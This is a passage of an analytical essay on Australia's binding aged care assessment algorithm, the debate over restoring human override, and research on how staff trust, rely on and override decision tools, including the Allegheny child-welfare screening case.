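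The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because it depends on what assessors enter first. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reported that workers disagreed. The two sides were talking about different things, since assessors still supply the input but no longer have any say over the result.

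There is little direct evidence of how assessors have responded. Scarr quoted one who felt "fury and frustration" and called the ban on overrides the worst thing the government had done. He also quoted a complaint that the scoring was "ridiculously simplistic". The Medical Republic reported that officials could not tell senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results. It would be useful to know whether the department keeps this count.

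Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, also said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients get higher levels, and the group had a strong incentive to collect the worst cases, so the number is weak evidence of how common errors are. But the tool repeatedly failed to recognise urgency in people with motor neurone disease, who can deteriorate within weeks, and on 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them, as Liao reports.

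This is the rigidity that Dedyaev described. Making an exception required a new rule that helps only people with that diagnosis, so people with other illnesses that progress quickly must wait for another rule.

### What the review figures can tell

A person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department in writing to review it. Figures for these requests differ between sources, mostly because the sources date from different months.

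| Source | Date | Requests since 1 November 2025 | Finalised | Decision changed | Changed, as a share of finalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Medical Republic | Senate hearing, early 2026 | about 800 | 181 | 24 | 13% |
| Liao | Early June 2026 | 989 | 606 | 132 | 22% |

The later figures cover 606 finalised requests. Liao lists 92 where the reviewer upheld the decision, 132 where the reviewer changed it, 215 that people withdrew and 102 that had no legal standing. These add up to 541, leaving 65 unaccounted for. Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or changed. A critic could honestly quote that figure, though the department could just as honestly quote 13%.

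Neither figure is the tool's error rate, since the people who ask for a review are those with most reason to think that something went wrong. Few people ask for one. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, they would have completed well over 100,000 in the seven months to June, and fewer than 1% of those would have led to a request. Most people may have got a reasonable level, or many frail people may not have known they could complain or may have assumed that the computer was right.

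Liao compares the 989 requests with 170 in all of 2024–25, under the old assessment system. The newer figure covers about seven months, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. The algorithm surely accounts for some of the increase, but a new Act, a new programme and months of bad press came at the same time, and any of them could also have prompted requests.

The changed decisions also do not prove that the algorithm is wrong. The minister has said that even the head of the department would need new legislation to exercise discretion over a level. If so, an internal reviewer is presumably bound by the same criteria and can change a level only by finding different facts. Many of the 132 may therefore be cases where the assessor entered a fact wrongly or missed one. When the answers are right but the algorithm weights them wrongly for that person, the review may well confirm the result.

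### The government's case for a binding result

The government removed the override to make assessments more consistent. Pugh told the Senate that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Population differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. That is weaker evidence, because money also goes unspent when nobody nearby can provide the care.

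A care budget is limited, so if one region's assessors are generous, people elsewhere wait longer. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average. Rae claimed that restoring the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these figures unsubstantiated. They would make sense only if assessors overrode the tool very often and nearly always upwards, which would mean a serious problem with either the assessors or the tool.

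An algorithm guarantees that two people with the same answers get the same level, which supports the argument from consistency, but two people with the same needs may have different answers recorded. One may be assessed by phone and the other at home. In the 2023 trial, the use of cognition tests depended partly on whether the department had sent a reminder. Pugh conceded that the IAT "is only as strong as the information entered into it". Making the result binding stops assessors from introducing variation at the end of the process, but they still introduce it when they collect the information, where it is harder to see.

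### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the IAT on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The main concern was that assessors cannot change a result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, because the law gives them no authority to do so.

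The second concern was secrecy, because public information did not adequately explain how the IAT turns answers into results. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the official who wrote about the regression equations had said that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because anyone who has the equations can follow the calculation, but the department had not published them. The Ombudsman's report also found that the department had not complied with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations about automated decisions.

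On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. The department's readiness for an audit depends on whether they can, because nobody could work out the effect of the compounding factors from the Rules alone.

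In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps explain why accounts of the testing seem to conflict. Liao reports evidence at a Senate estimates hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before rollout, whereas the department speaks of 22,000 live trials. The live trials tested the questions and supplied data, but they could not test the final algorithm, which came later. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials also admitted there had been no consultation on that final version.

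The 200,000 assessments are a better argument than critics tend to allow, because with that many cases designers can see whether a level is filling up faster than expected or whether a particular group is repeatedly assigned the lowest level. But each assessment records only the answers and the level the tool returned, so even more cases would not show what people really needed unless someone independent also assessed the same people.

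EconoTimes notes that the Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often people received an incorrect outcome. The report therefore does not prove that the IAT gets many people wrong, but its main finding does not depend on a high error rate. If the tool were right 99% of the time, to take an illustrative figure, 200,000 assessments a year would still leave 2,000 people with a wrong level that their assessor could not overrule.

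The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates override the tool with their own decision when its result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

### Attempts to bring judgement back

By then the government had already made some concessions. Until June 2026 the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it. A delegate who found an error after the decision had 42 days to request a correction. From 29 June, delegates can return an assessment for amendment before they decide, and they see both the original and revised results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Earlier that month the department had also started showing assessors more about how their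 answers contribute to the level.

Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the IAT, called the editing function a "potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies". The function does let the delegate catch a mistake, such as a fall the assessor forgot to record, before Mrs Hale gets her letter. But it doesn't help someone whose level is wrong even though all the answers are correct. It may also make input shaping easier, because the delegate can see whether a changed answer has raised the level.

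The Senate passed a bill to restore the override three days after the editing function was due to start. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) gives the date as 2 July and lists the co-sponsors as the Greens, the Coalition opposition and Pocock. Only Labor, the governing party, voted against it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give a right to reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thinks the algorithm got it wrong.

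Accounts of the override differ slightly. Liao describes a power to vary any result an assessor judges wrong, while Aged Care Insite describes a power to overturn results that understate a person's needs or priority. The difference matters for the budget, because an override that can only raise results can only add cost. It also matters for consistency, because some of the old system's unfairness came from assessors who were too generous.

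The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae promised an alternative that would let a delegate escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then exercise discretion over the decision. Egan reports that Rae expected this to help a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs". Anne Ruston, the opposition senator who introduced the bill, replied that older people needed the override in legislation immediately, not a mechanism that might appear months later.

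Rae's plan would let the delegate who knows the case escalate it to someone else, but not override the result. Its advantage over an ordinary review is that Mrs Hale would not have to spot the error herself. The plan's success depends largely on how many cases the department will take, because delegates will probably stop sending them if they learn that it accepts only a handful.

The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms. It says it will publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

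The Senate referred Support at Home to its Community Affairs References Committee for inquiry three days after the programme began (*Support at Home Program*, 2025). In July 2026 the Inspector-General of Aged Care, an official watchdog, argued for a "preventive reset" of the whole programme in a submission to the inquiry (*Inquiry into the Support at Home Program*, 2026). In late November the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people contribute to the cost of their care, according to Cedar News (*Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026).

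Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a very short summary, says that the committee called for immediate changes to the law in its interim report and blamed flawed scoring for delays that push people into hospital or residential care too early. The claim about delays is much stronger than the Ombudsman's, and the summary gives no figures for it. The summary sensibly points out that an override does not repair the scoring that made it necessary. But rebuilding the scoring will take a long time, and an override would at least help people being assessed in the meantime.

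### A similar plan for disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, has planned a similar system. Software would generate a person's budget from an assessment of their support needs. The delegate could accept the budget or send the person for reassessment, but could not alter the amount. Aged care delegates have been in much the same position since the editing function arrived. Under both designs, officials can question the inputs, but they cannot reject an amount they think is wrong when the inputs are right.

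The plan's present status is less clear than the IAT's. On 17 August 2026, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the Senate was debating an NDIS reform bill and would probably pass it that week with Coalition support. The bill largely kept cuts from the May budget, which forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years. Passing the bill would not by itself bring the tool into use, and it is uncertain whether anyone has yet received a generated budget that a delegate could not change.

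The savings target is a reason to watch who controls the weights. A small change to a formula lowers or raises every later budget that depends on it, and staff can't soften the effect where they can't alter individual amounts. The government may well change the formula fairly, but unless the formula is public, participants would find it hard to tell whether a change was meant to correct an error or to cut spending.

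### How the four predictions fare

The case loosely fits the prediction about trust. Some assessors are angry, and at least one put the ban on overrides first among her complaints. But the evidence comes from people whom journalists and politicians chose to quote, and no one appears to have surveyed assessors before and after November 2025. The complaint about simplistic scoring also suggests another possible cause of distrust. If assessors distrust the IAT only because they think it is inaccurate, letting them override it would not restore their trust, and the prediction would be wrong about the cause.

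The prediction that more errors would first come to light at review has some support, since both review requests and changed decisions have risen. The other half of the prediction was that assessors would report a smaller share of the errors they notice. Whether they do is unknown, because officials could not even say how often delegates had challenged a result. The anger in the press might count slightly against the prediction, since some staff are plainly still speaking up, although they may have stopped telling the department.

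The prediction about input shaping can't yet be tested in this case, although the department probably holds the data needed. It could check whether scores began to bunch just above the thresholds after November 2025, allowing for the simultaneous changes to the algorithm and the law. It could also compare the original and revised results in the files that delegates have returned since 29 June. If the revisions nearly always raise the level, either assessors' mistakes mostly set it too low or some assessors are adjusting their answers to reach the level they want.

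The prediction about audits is also untested, because no audit has taken place. Rintoul reports that officials acknowledged this, and the ANAO lists the system only as a potential audit topic. The independent review due in 2027 could test the prediction by having second assessors see a sample of people who have already been assessed, if its terms allow it to look beyond the calculation.

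## How staff come to trust or distrust a decision tool

Every assessment under Support at Home ends in the level the algorithm returned, so a manager who looked only at usage would think assessors had accepted the tool completely, even though some are furious about it.

Trust is an attitude that combines what someone expects of a tool with how willing they are to depend on it, while reliance is the behaviour of using the tool's result. The two tend to go together when staff have a choice. When use is compulsory, staff always use the result whatever they think of it, so the records don't show whether an assessor finds the levels fair or absurd.

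Optional tools have a milder version of the same problem. When level 4 takes far more work to enter than level 3, Mrs Hale's delegate may accept level 3 either because she agrees with it or because she is tired.

### What trust rests on

Much research on trust in organisations starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In their model, people judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to government. Ability means that the system reliably produces accurate results, benevolence means that the agency cares about people's interests, and integrity means that the agency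 acts honestly, openly and accountably.

An assessor who doubts a tool's benevolence is doubting the agency behind it, since software has no intentions. She may think the points table is accurate for most people and still distrust it because she suspects the agency set the thresholds to save money. A more accurate table wouldn't change her mind, but an honest account of how the agency chose the thresholds might.

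The words about control in the 1995 definition also matter. A delegate who can replace level 3 with level 4 has less need to trust the tool, since she doesn't have to accept a bad result. A right to override could therefore make staff use a tool more without improving their opinion of it.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust should match what the tool can do. People reject good results if they trust it too little and accept bad ones if they trust it too much. Suppose the points table gives the right level to 95 applicants in 100, and most of the other five are about to lose a family carer. An assessor who trusts the table in general but not for Mrs Hale has about the right amount of trust in it. But if the result is binding, the assessor has to accept it even where she knows the table fails.

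### Advice that officers were free to ignore

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three crime reports (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and, for each, chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI tool recommended one of the places. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without using a working model.

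The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would favour. Cash machine robbers, for example, nearly always escape by motorway in fast cars. For each report, the researchers randomly varied whether the tool recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

Selten and colleagues asked officers to rate their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice fitted the officers' professional judgement and about 4.9 when it went against it. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and officers tended to trust even advice they disagreed with. The paper's claim that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm their views is stronger than these ratings support.

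Giving reasons for the tool's advice made no statistically significant difference to trust. For unwelcome advice, average trust was 4.73 without a reason and 4.98 with one. The difference could be chance, or a small effect that 294 responses were too few to detect. The reasons were also only a sentence or so long. Telling an officer that a location stops suspects from reaching the next town helps explain the recommendation, but doesn't show how often the tool is right.

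Officers who trusted the advice more were somewhat more likely to follow it. This part of the result is a correlation, and officers who already preferred the recommended place would probably both trust the advice and follow it.

The findings also call for caution because most of the roughly 400 officers who were sent the survey didn't complete it. In addition, among officers who got advice without a reason, those who got welcome advice had more general trust in technology than those who got unwelcome advice. Selten and colleagues thought this gap, of less than 0.6 of a point, was too small to matter and suggested that the advice itself might have caused it. But the effect they were trying to measure was only about 0.4 of a point.

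The scenarios also had no known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers who doubted the tool were right to do so. The officers trusted the tool least when it disagreed with them, which is when a second opinion is most useful. If staff trust a tool mostly when it agrees with them, their trust is a poor guide to its quality.

### A small right to adjust

The best-known experiments on giving people control over a tool's result used students and online workers, not officials. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a simple statistical model built from data on thousands of earlier students. They knew its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

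The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory. Among those who had to take the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. The second study, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom this effect required:

| Adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
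| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People cared a good deal about having some control, but hardly at all about how much they had. Those who could adjust the model's output also made smaller errors on average, mainly because more of them used the model.

In both studies, however, Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its error. The right to adjust had raised reliance without raising trust, as one would expect from the 1995 definition.

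The third study came closer to testing a binding result. About half of its 818 online participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged for ten students, while the others could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or as much as they liked. People who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model predicted better than they did. They were also more willing to use a model for the next ten students. Those limited to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

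This is some of the best evidence for the first of the four predictions from socio-technical theory, that people will trust a tool less when its result is binding. But the participants were predicting test scores. They didn't have to explain a prediction to an 81-year-old and her daughter, and they could soon see how accurate they had been, which an assessor often can't.

In the first two studies, a little freedom improved accuracy because it persuaded people to use a model they would otherwise have rejected. A public agency that makes its tool binding doesn't need to persuade staff to use it, so it can't expect the same gain in accuracy from loosening the rule, though its staff might be more satisfied.

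Officials may also differ from the people in these samples. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) dispute that people generally distrust algorithms, since people readily use spell-check and Google Search. In their experiments, lay people tended to favour advice from an algorithm, but experienced professionals were more inclined to discount advice.

### People on the receiving end

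*The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) describes two survey experiments that tested how fair 109 Dutch public employees found the procedure when managers used algorithms for decisions such as where to send police staff. Nagtegaal expected perceived fairness to depend on how complex the decision was. *Of rules and trust* (Galdames, 2023), a master's thesis that reviews this research, reports that complex decisions seemed fairer when an algorithm assisted a person than when it replaced one, but that other studies are less consistent.

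These employees were judging decisions about themselves and their colleagues, so their position was closer to Mrs Hale's than to that of her assessor, who has to use the tool and defend its result to someone else. The experiments also measured fairness, which is related to trust but not the same. An assessor can think a procedure is fair because it treats everyone alike, and still expect it to get Mrs Hale's level wrong.

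Surveys of the public require the same care. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with safeguards such as accuracy checks and a human power to override. This finding is useful to a government that wants public support, but it is not evidence about staff, who know how those safeguards work in practice when they are busy.

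### What staff think of tools at work

Recent interviews suggest that staff's trust in automation depends at least as much on the kind of work they do as on the technology. *Front-Line Public Servants’ Values and Perceptions of Process Automation* (Huynh, 2025), a master's thesis, compares welfare staff in Estonia and Denmark. Those who handled benefits mostly applied clear criteria to standard data from state databases. They liked their existing automation, thought it faster and more consistent, and were open to more as long as people kept oversight. Those who arranged social services for vulnerable people were sceptical of more automation. They worried about losing their discretion, causing harm, and using software that would miss what a client's face or tone of voice reveals.

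Both groups may be right. Coded rules are better suited to an income test than to a conversation about whether someone is coping. Home care assessment involves both, so one assessor could reasonably trust the part of a tool that checks Mrs Hale's pension and distrust the part that decides how much help she needs. But the comparison is a little uneven, because benefits staff described automation they used every day, while the service staff had little of it and partly described their fears.

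Huynh also reviews Swedish studies of staff whose routine tasks had been automated. They often became responsible for monitoring the software late and unexpectedly, and sometimes lacked the skills to do it. Staff in that position struggle to judge a tool sensibly and can easily come to resent it.

Staff don't form their views of a decision tool alone. Flügge et al. (2021) studied job placement in Denmark, where, according to Huynh, caseworkers reach decisions through shared records and teamwork. One bad result can become a story that the whole office knows. Experiments that show one person a single recommendation don't measure how colleagues influence each other.

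In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a learned model that scores each family's risk. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) watched the screeners work and interviewed them for *Improving Human–AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The screeners knew little about which data the model used or how it weighed them. They coped by comparing scores with what they knew of the families, guessing a score before looking at it, and discussing with colleagues what might have raised it.

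Because the model's workings were kept from them, the screeners formed their beliefs about it from scattered cases, with nobody to tell them when a theory was wrong. Some of their disagreement with the scores reflected a different concern rather than distrust. The model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, whereas the screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Some also felt pressure from the organisation to go along with the score, so their use of it is not a reliable sign of trust. The study covers a small number of people in one agency, so it can show how such habits arise but not how common they are.

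### A tool that even its critics accepted

Early automation went badly at Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes for the Australian state of New South Wales. The agency can use a garnishee order to take unpaid fines directly from a debtor's bank account. After it automated these orders, their number rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% collected any money, and the system took no account of whether someone was homeless or ill. Complaints followed, and the state Ombudsman then held an inquiry.

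In 2018 the department introduced a machine-learning model to find people who resembled customers the department already knew to be vulnerable. The model takes them off the garnishee list, and a caseworker then contacts them and may offer an alternative, such as a course or drug rehabilitation. The state government later cited this as an example of trustworthy AI, and the Ombudsman ended his investigation satisfied. Smith and colleagues attribute this outcome to six practices.

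| Practice | What Revenue NSW did |
|---|---|
| A purpose that helps customers | Used the model to stop penalties, never to pick people to penalise |
| Radical honesty | Discussed its failures with the Ombudsman, Legal Aid and union delegates, and took questions from staff every fortnight |
| Varied expertise | Had data scientists sit with caseworkers and listen to calls |
| Testing and monitoring | Kept a fixed model in service and replaced it only when a newer one was more accurate and still explainable |
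| Human discretion | Let staff review and reverse the model's results |
| Support from law and oversight | Took legal advice, commissioned independent audits and asked for laws that reduced its own powers |

Caseworkers helped shape the tool, an approach Enid Mumford advocated. They explained to the data scientists how they recognised domestic violence or real hardship, and the developers chose decision trees, which people can trace, over neural networks. Some staff had feared for their jobs. One leader started fortnightly meetings, called "Just Inform Me, Just Ask Me", where staff were sometimes told that nobody knew the answer yet. A senior leader recalled that this openness lowered trust at first but raised it later.

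The study by Smith and colleagues provides weaker evidence of front-line staff's trust in the model than its title suggests. They interviewed 14 people. By job title, seven were from Revenue NSW (six leaders and a data engineer), and the other seven were central government officials, regulators and a politician. None is listed as a front-line caseworker, so the account of staff trust comes largely from the people who ran the project. The researchers also chose the case because it had gone well, and the department's responsible senior executive approved the study for publication.

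The strongest figure is for public complaints about garnishee orders, which fell by 87%, from 214 in 2015–16 to 28 in 2019–20. The Ombudsman credited the model. But the department also began leaving a minimum balance in people's accounts in 2016 and added a human check in 2019, and either change could explain part of the fall.

The tool was also easy to trust. If it wrongly flagged someone as vulnerable, that person escaped a penalty and the state lost a little money. One interviewee said that winning support was "incredibly easy" because the aim was to reduce harm, and that it would have been much harder for a model that targeted garnishee orders. A vulnerable person whom the model missed stayed on the list, so Smith and colleagues go too far when they write that neither kind of error could disadvantage customers. Still, most of the tool's mistakes did customers no harm, whereas a mistake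 by Mrs Hale's tool could leave her without dinner.

Staff exercised less judgement than the slogans implied. One senior leader told the researchers, "A human being has the last laugh." In practice, for people still on the list, a delegated officer checked a traffic-light report and approved the garnishee order if all the lights were green. The department spent four years revising this report to address concerns that officers were merely rubber-stamping the orders.

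Smith and colleagues contrast this with the rule-based Robodebt scheme, whose leaders failed to consult key outsiders, ignored warnings and told staff to accept the calculations. The contrast is fair, but the two schemes differed in nearly every respect, so comparing them can't show which of the six practices mattered most. The benevolent purpose alone might explain much of the difference.

### When audit stands in for understanding

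Galdames expected officials to like a tool less if they knew they would have to answer for its decisions. This was tested at Chile's Institute of Social Services, where rule-based software checks each pension or grant application against 94 criteria. Nine officials, from analysts to heads of department, gave interviews in late 2022.

The staff had little discretion and knew almost nothing about how the software worked internally or where it ran. They also felt watched, because the national pensions regulator and the institute's own auditors constantly examined their work. Yet they trusted the software and mostly preferred it to doing the job by hand. They even liked the audits. One analyst said that receiving the regulator's instructions through headquarters "gives me confidence".

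Galdames suggests that staff came to trust the software because of the chain of audits and supervisors around it. They could not inspect it themselves, but they believed that someone competent was doing so for them. Most people trust lifts and aeroplanes in much the same way. The case also gives reason to doubt that a binding result always breeds distrust, since these officials trusted the software even though they could do little more than accept or reject its output.

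Other explanations are possible. The software spared staff much tedious work, and several of them had no real alternative to compare it with. Staff also knew the eligibility rules well, because the rules came from pension law, so they could recognise an odd result and query it even though the code was opaque to them. Checking odd results was part of their daily work. Australia's aged care assessors could not do the same with the third layer of their algorithm, because its weights were not public.

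Galdames did not interview anyone from the IT division, although everyone else said that responsibility for the software ended there. Officials avoided the word "error" and said that the system was under continuous improvement. Galdames warns that trust in the software can turn into over-reliance, as specialists stick to their own tasks and assume that somebody else has checked the rest. If the auditors make the same assumption about the specialists, everyone, including staff who rely on the audit, can end up trusting software that nobody has tested.

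### Whether the trust is deserved

The experiments show fairly clearly that people, or at least those who aren't officials, use a tool more when they can adjust its output. Once they have worked with the tool, being able to adjust it can also make them think better of it. They need very little control for this to happen. Letting them adjust predictions by 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust by 10, even though the predictions were off by 17.5 on average. An agency could therefore let assessors add or remove half an hour of help a week and might well make them happier, while Mrs Hale, who needs the next level up, would be little better off. Staff deserve the right to make adjustments large enough to correct the mistakes they find.

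Transparency has a less certain effect on trust, partly because the term covers many different things. A one-sentence explanation had little effect on Dutch police officers. Selten and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations helped users spot an algorithm's mistakes, and others in which explanations persuaded users to follow incorrect advice. Knowing the rules seems to have helped build trust in Chile, though nine interviews are too few to confirm it.

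Telling people a tool's average error can also backfire. All of Dietvorst's participants knew the model's average error, and most of those who couldn't adjust its predictions rejected it, even though they would have done better with it than with their own guesses. They couldn't tell from an average which predictions to doubt, so they trusted all of them too little.

Mrs Hale's assessor would benefit more from knowing where the tool goes wrong. If the agency independently checked a sample of cases and told staff that the points table works badly for people about to lose a family carer, the assessor would trust it less for Mrs Hale and perhaps more for everyone else. A staff survey might record this as a fall in trust, similar to the early dip at Revenue NSW, but the assessor's trust would better match the tool's reliability.

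## How often staff override a tool, and whether they are right

An assessor may know that the points table fails people who are about to lose a family carer, but can act on that knowledge only if someone on the case is allowed to override the result. Agencies that allow overrides can measure the override rate, which is the share of cases in which staff who saw the tool's result replaced it.

Suppose delegates at Mrs Hale's agency change 2 levels in every 100. The tool may nearly always be right, the delegates may be too tired to check it, or they may remember a colleague who changed six levels in a week and had to explain each one to the regional manager. A rate of 20% would be no clearer, since staff could be correcting a bad tool's mistakes or raising the levels of people they like.

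An overall override rate is less useful than knowing how often staff override the tool when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right. Ideally, they would override most of the wrong results and hardly any of the right ones.

### When overrides make decisions worse

Suppose the tool gets 100 of 1,000 levels wrong. Staff in Office A correct 60 of those errors but also change 90 correct levels to wrong ones. They end up with 870 correct levels, 30 fewer than if they had accepted everything. Staff in Office B override the same number of levels, but more of their overrides are correct.

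| | Tool alone | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results that staff correct | none | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Right results that staff spoil | none | 90 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Override rate | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 90% | 87% | 93% |

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that staff correct, and *s* the share of its right results that they spoil. Overrides improve accuracy when

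*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

and staff break even when the two sides are equal. For a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *s*. In Office A it is only six times as high (60% against 10%). A quicker test gives the same answer: more than half of all overrides must be right, and in Office A only 60 of 150 are.

The same staff could improve accuracy if the tool were worse. If it got 200 of 1,000 levels wrong, Office A would correct 120 of them and spoil 80 of the 800 right ones, raising accuracy from 80% to 84%. With a tool that was right 99% of the time, staff would need to be 99 times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy, and few people can tell the two apart that well.

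These sums assume that staff who reject a wrong level pick the right one, which is far from certain when there are six levels. They also treat all errors as equally bad. If leaving a frail person without meals does more than one and a half times as much harm as giving someone an unnecessary hour of help, Office A's overrides might be worthwhile even at 87%, provided its corrections mostly help frail people who would otherwise go without meals.

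An override log can't supply these rates, because it doesn't show which results were wrong. An independent reviewer has to reassess a sample of cases, including some that staff did not override.

### The case for a binding result

The argument for binding staff rests on accuracy as well as cost and convenience. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas that used similar information. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he found, the formula did at least as well. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies from health and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a small minority of studies. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview,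 which casts doubt on the assumption that an assessor's visit gives her an advantage over the tool.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) favour human involvement, but in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* they acknowledge decades of research in which statistical models outperformed human experts at prediction.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that even simple models that gave each relevant factor the same weight often beat expert judges too. An official therefore can't dismiss Mrs Hale's points table just because a committee chose the points.

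Part of the explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while people don't. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers at Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. In a milder example, the share of people who got the top level of care under Australia's old home care system varied widely between regions.

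Overrides can reintroduce this inconsistency. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

But research on prediction supports making a tool's result binding only up to a point. Meehl himself gave the standard counterexample. A formula may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The departure of Mrs Hale's daughter is likewise a plainly relevant fact that the tool doesn't have. Meehl and his colleagues later warned that experts who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many, which is the problem in Office A.

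The studies also compared predictions with something that later happened, such as whether a patient relapsed. No later event can show whether a level of home care was right, because that depends partly on what the statute entitles people to. A formula might perfectly predict how many hours people like Mrs Hale go on to use and still give her too few.

### What screeners did when the scores were wrong

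A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff can recognise a bad result. In August 2016, call screeners began using the tool, a learned model that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

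Some database queries behind the model wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and less than 34% of the correct ones, which means they were somewhat more likely to override a label when it was wrong.

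Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Later decisions also supported the screeners' choices, as investigators accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, against 15% of the others in that range.

The screeners took some account of the tool. Before the launch, they had investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label if the model had been running. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the cases that received it.

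This is good evidence that experienced staff can catch some errors, but it doesn't provide the two rates in the worked example. A "wrong" score here means one the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still be misleading about the child, and a screener may have good reason to override it, for example if colleagues investigated the same family last month.

The screeners were also unusually well placed to spot mistakes. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which still held the correct facts. They had learned the job before the scores existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. Mrs Hale's delegate sees only the assessor's answers and the level the tool calculated from them, so she would probably do worse.

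### Race and the limits of the accuracy figures

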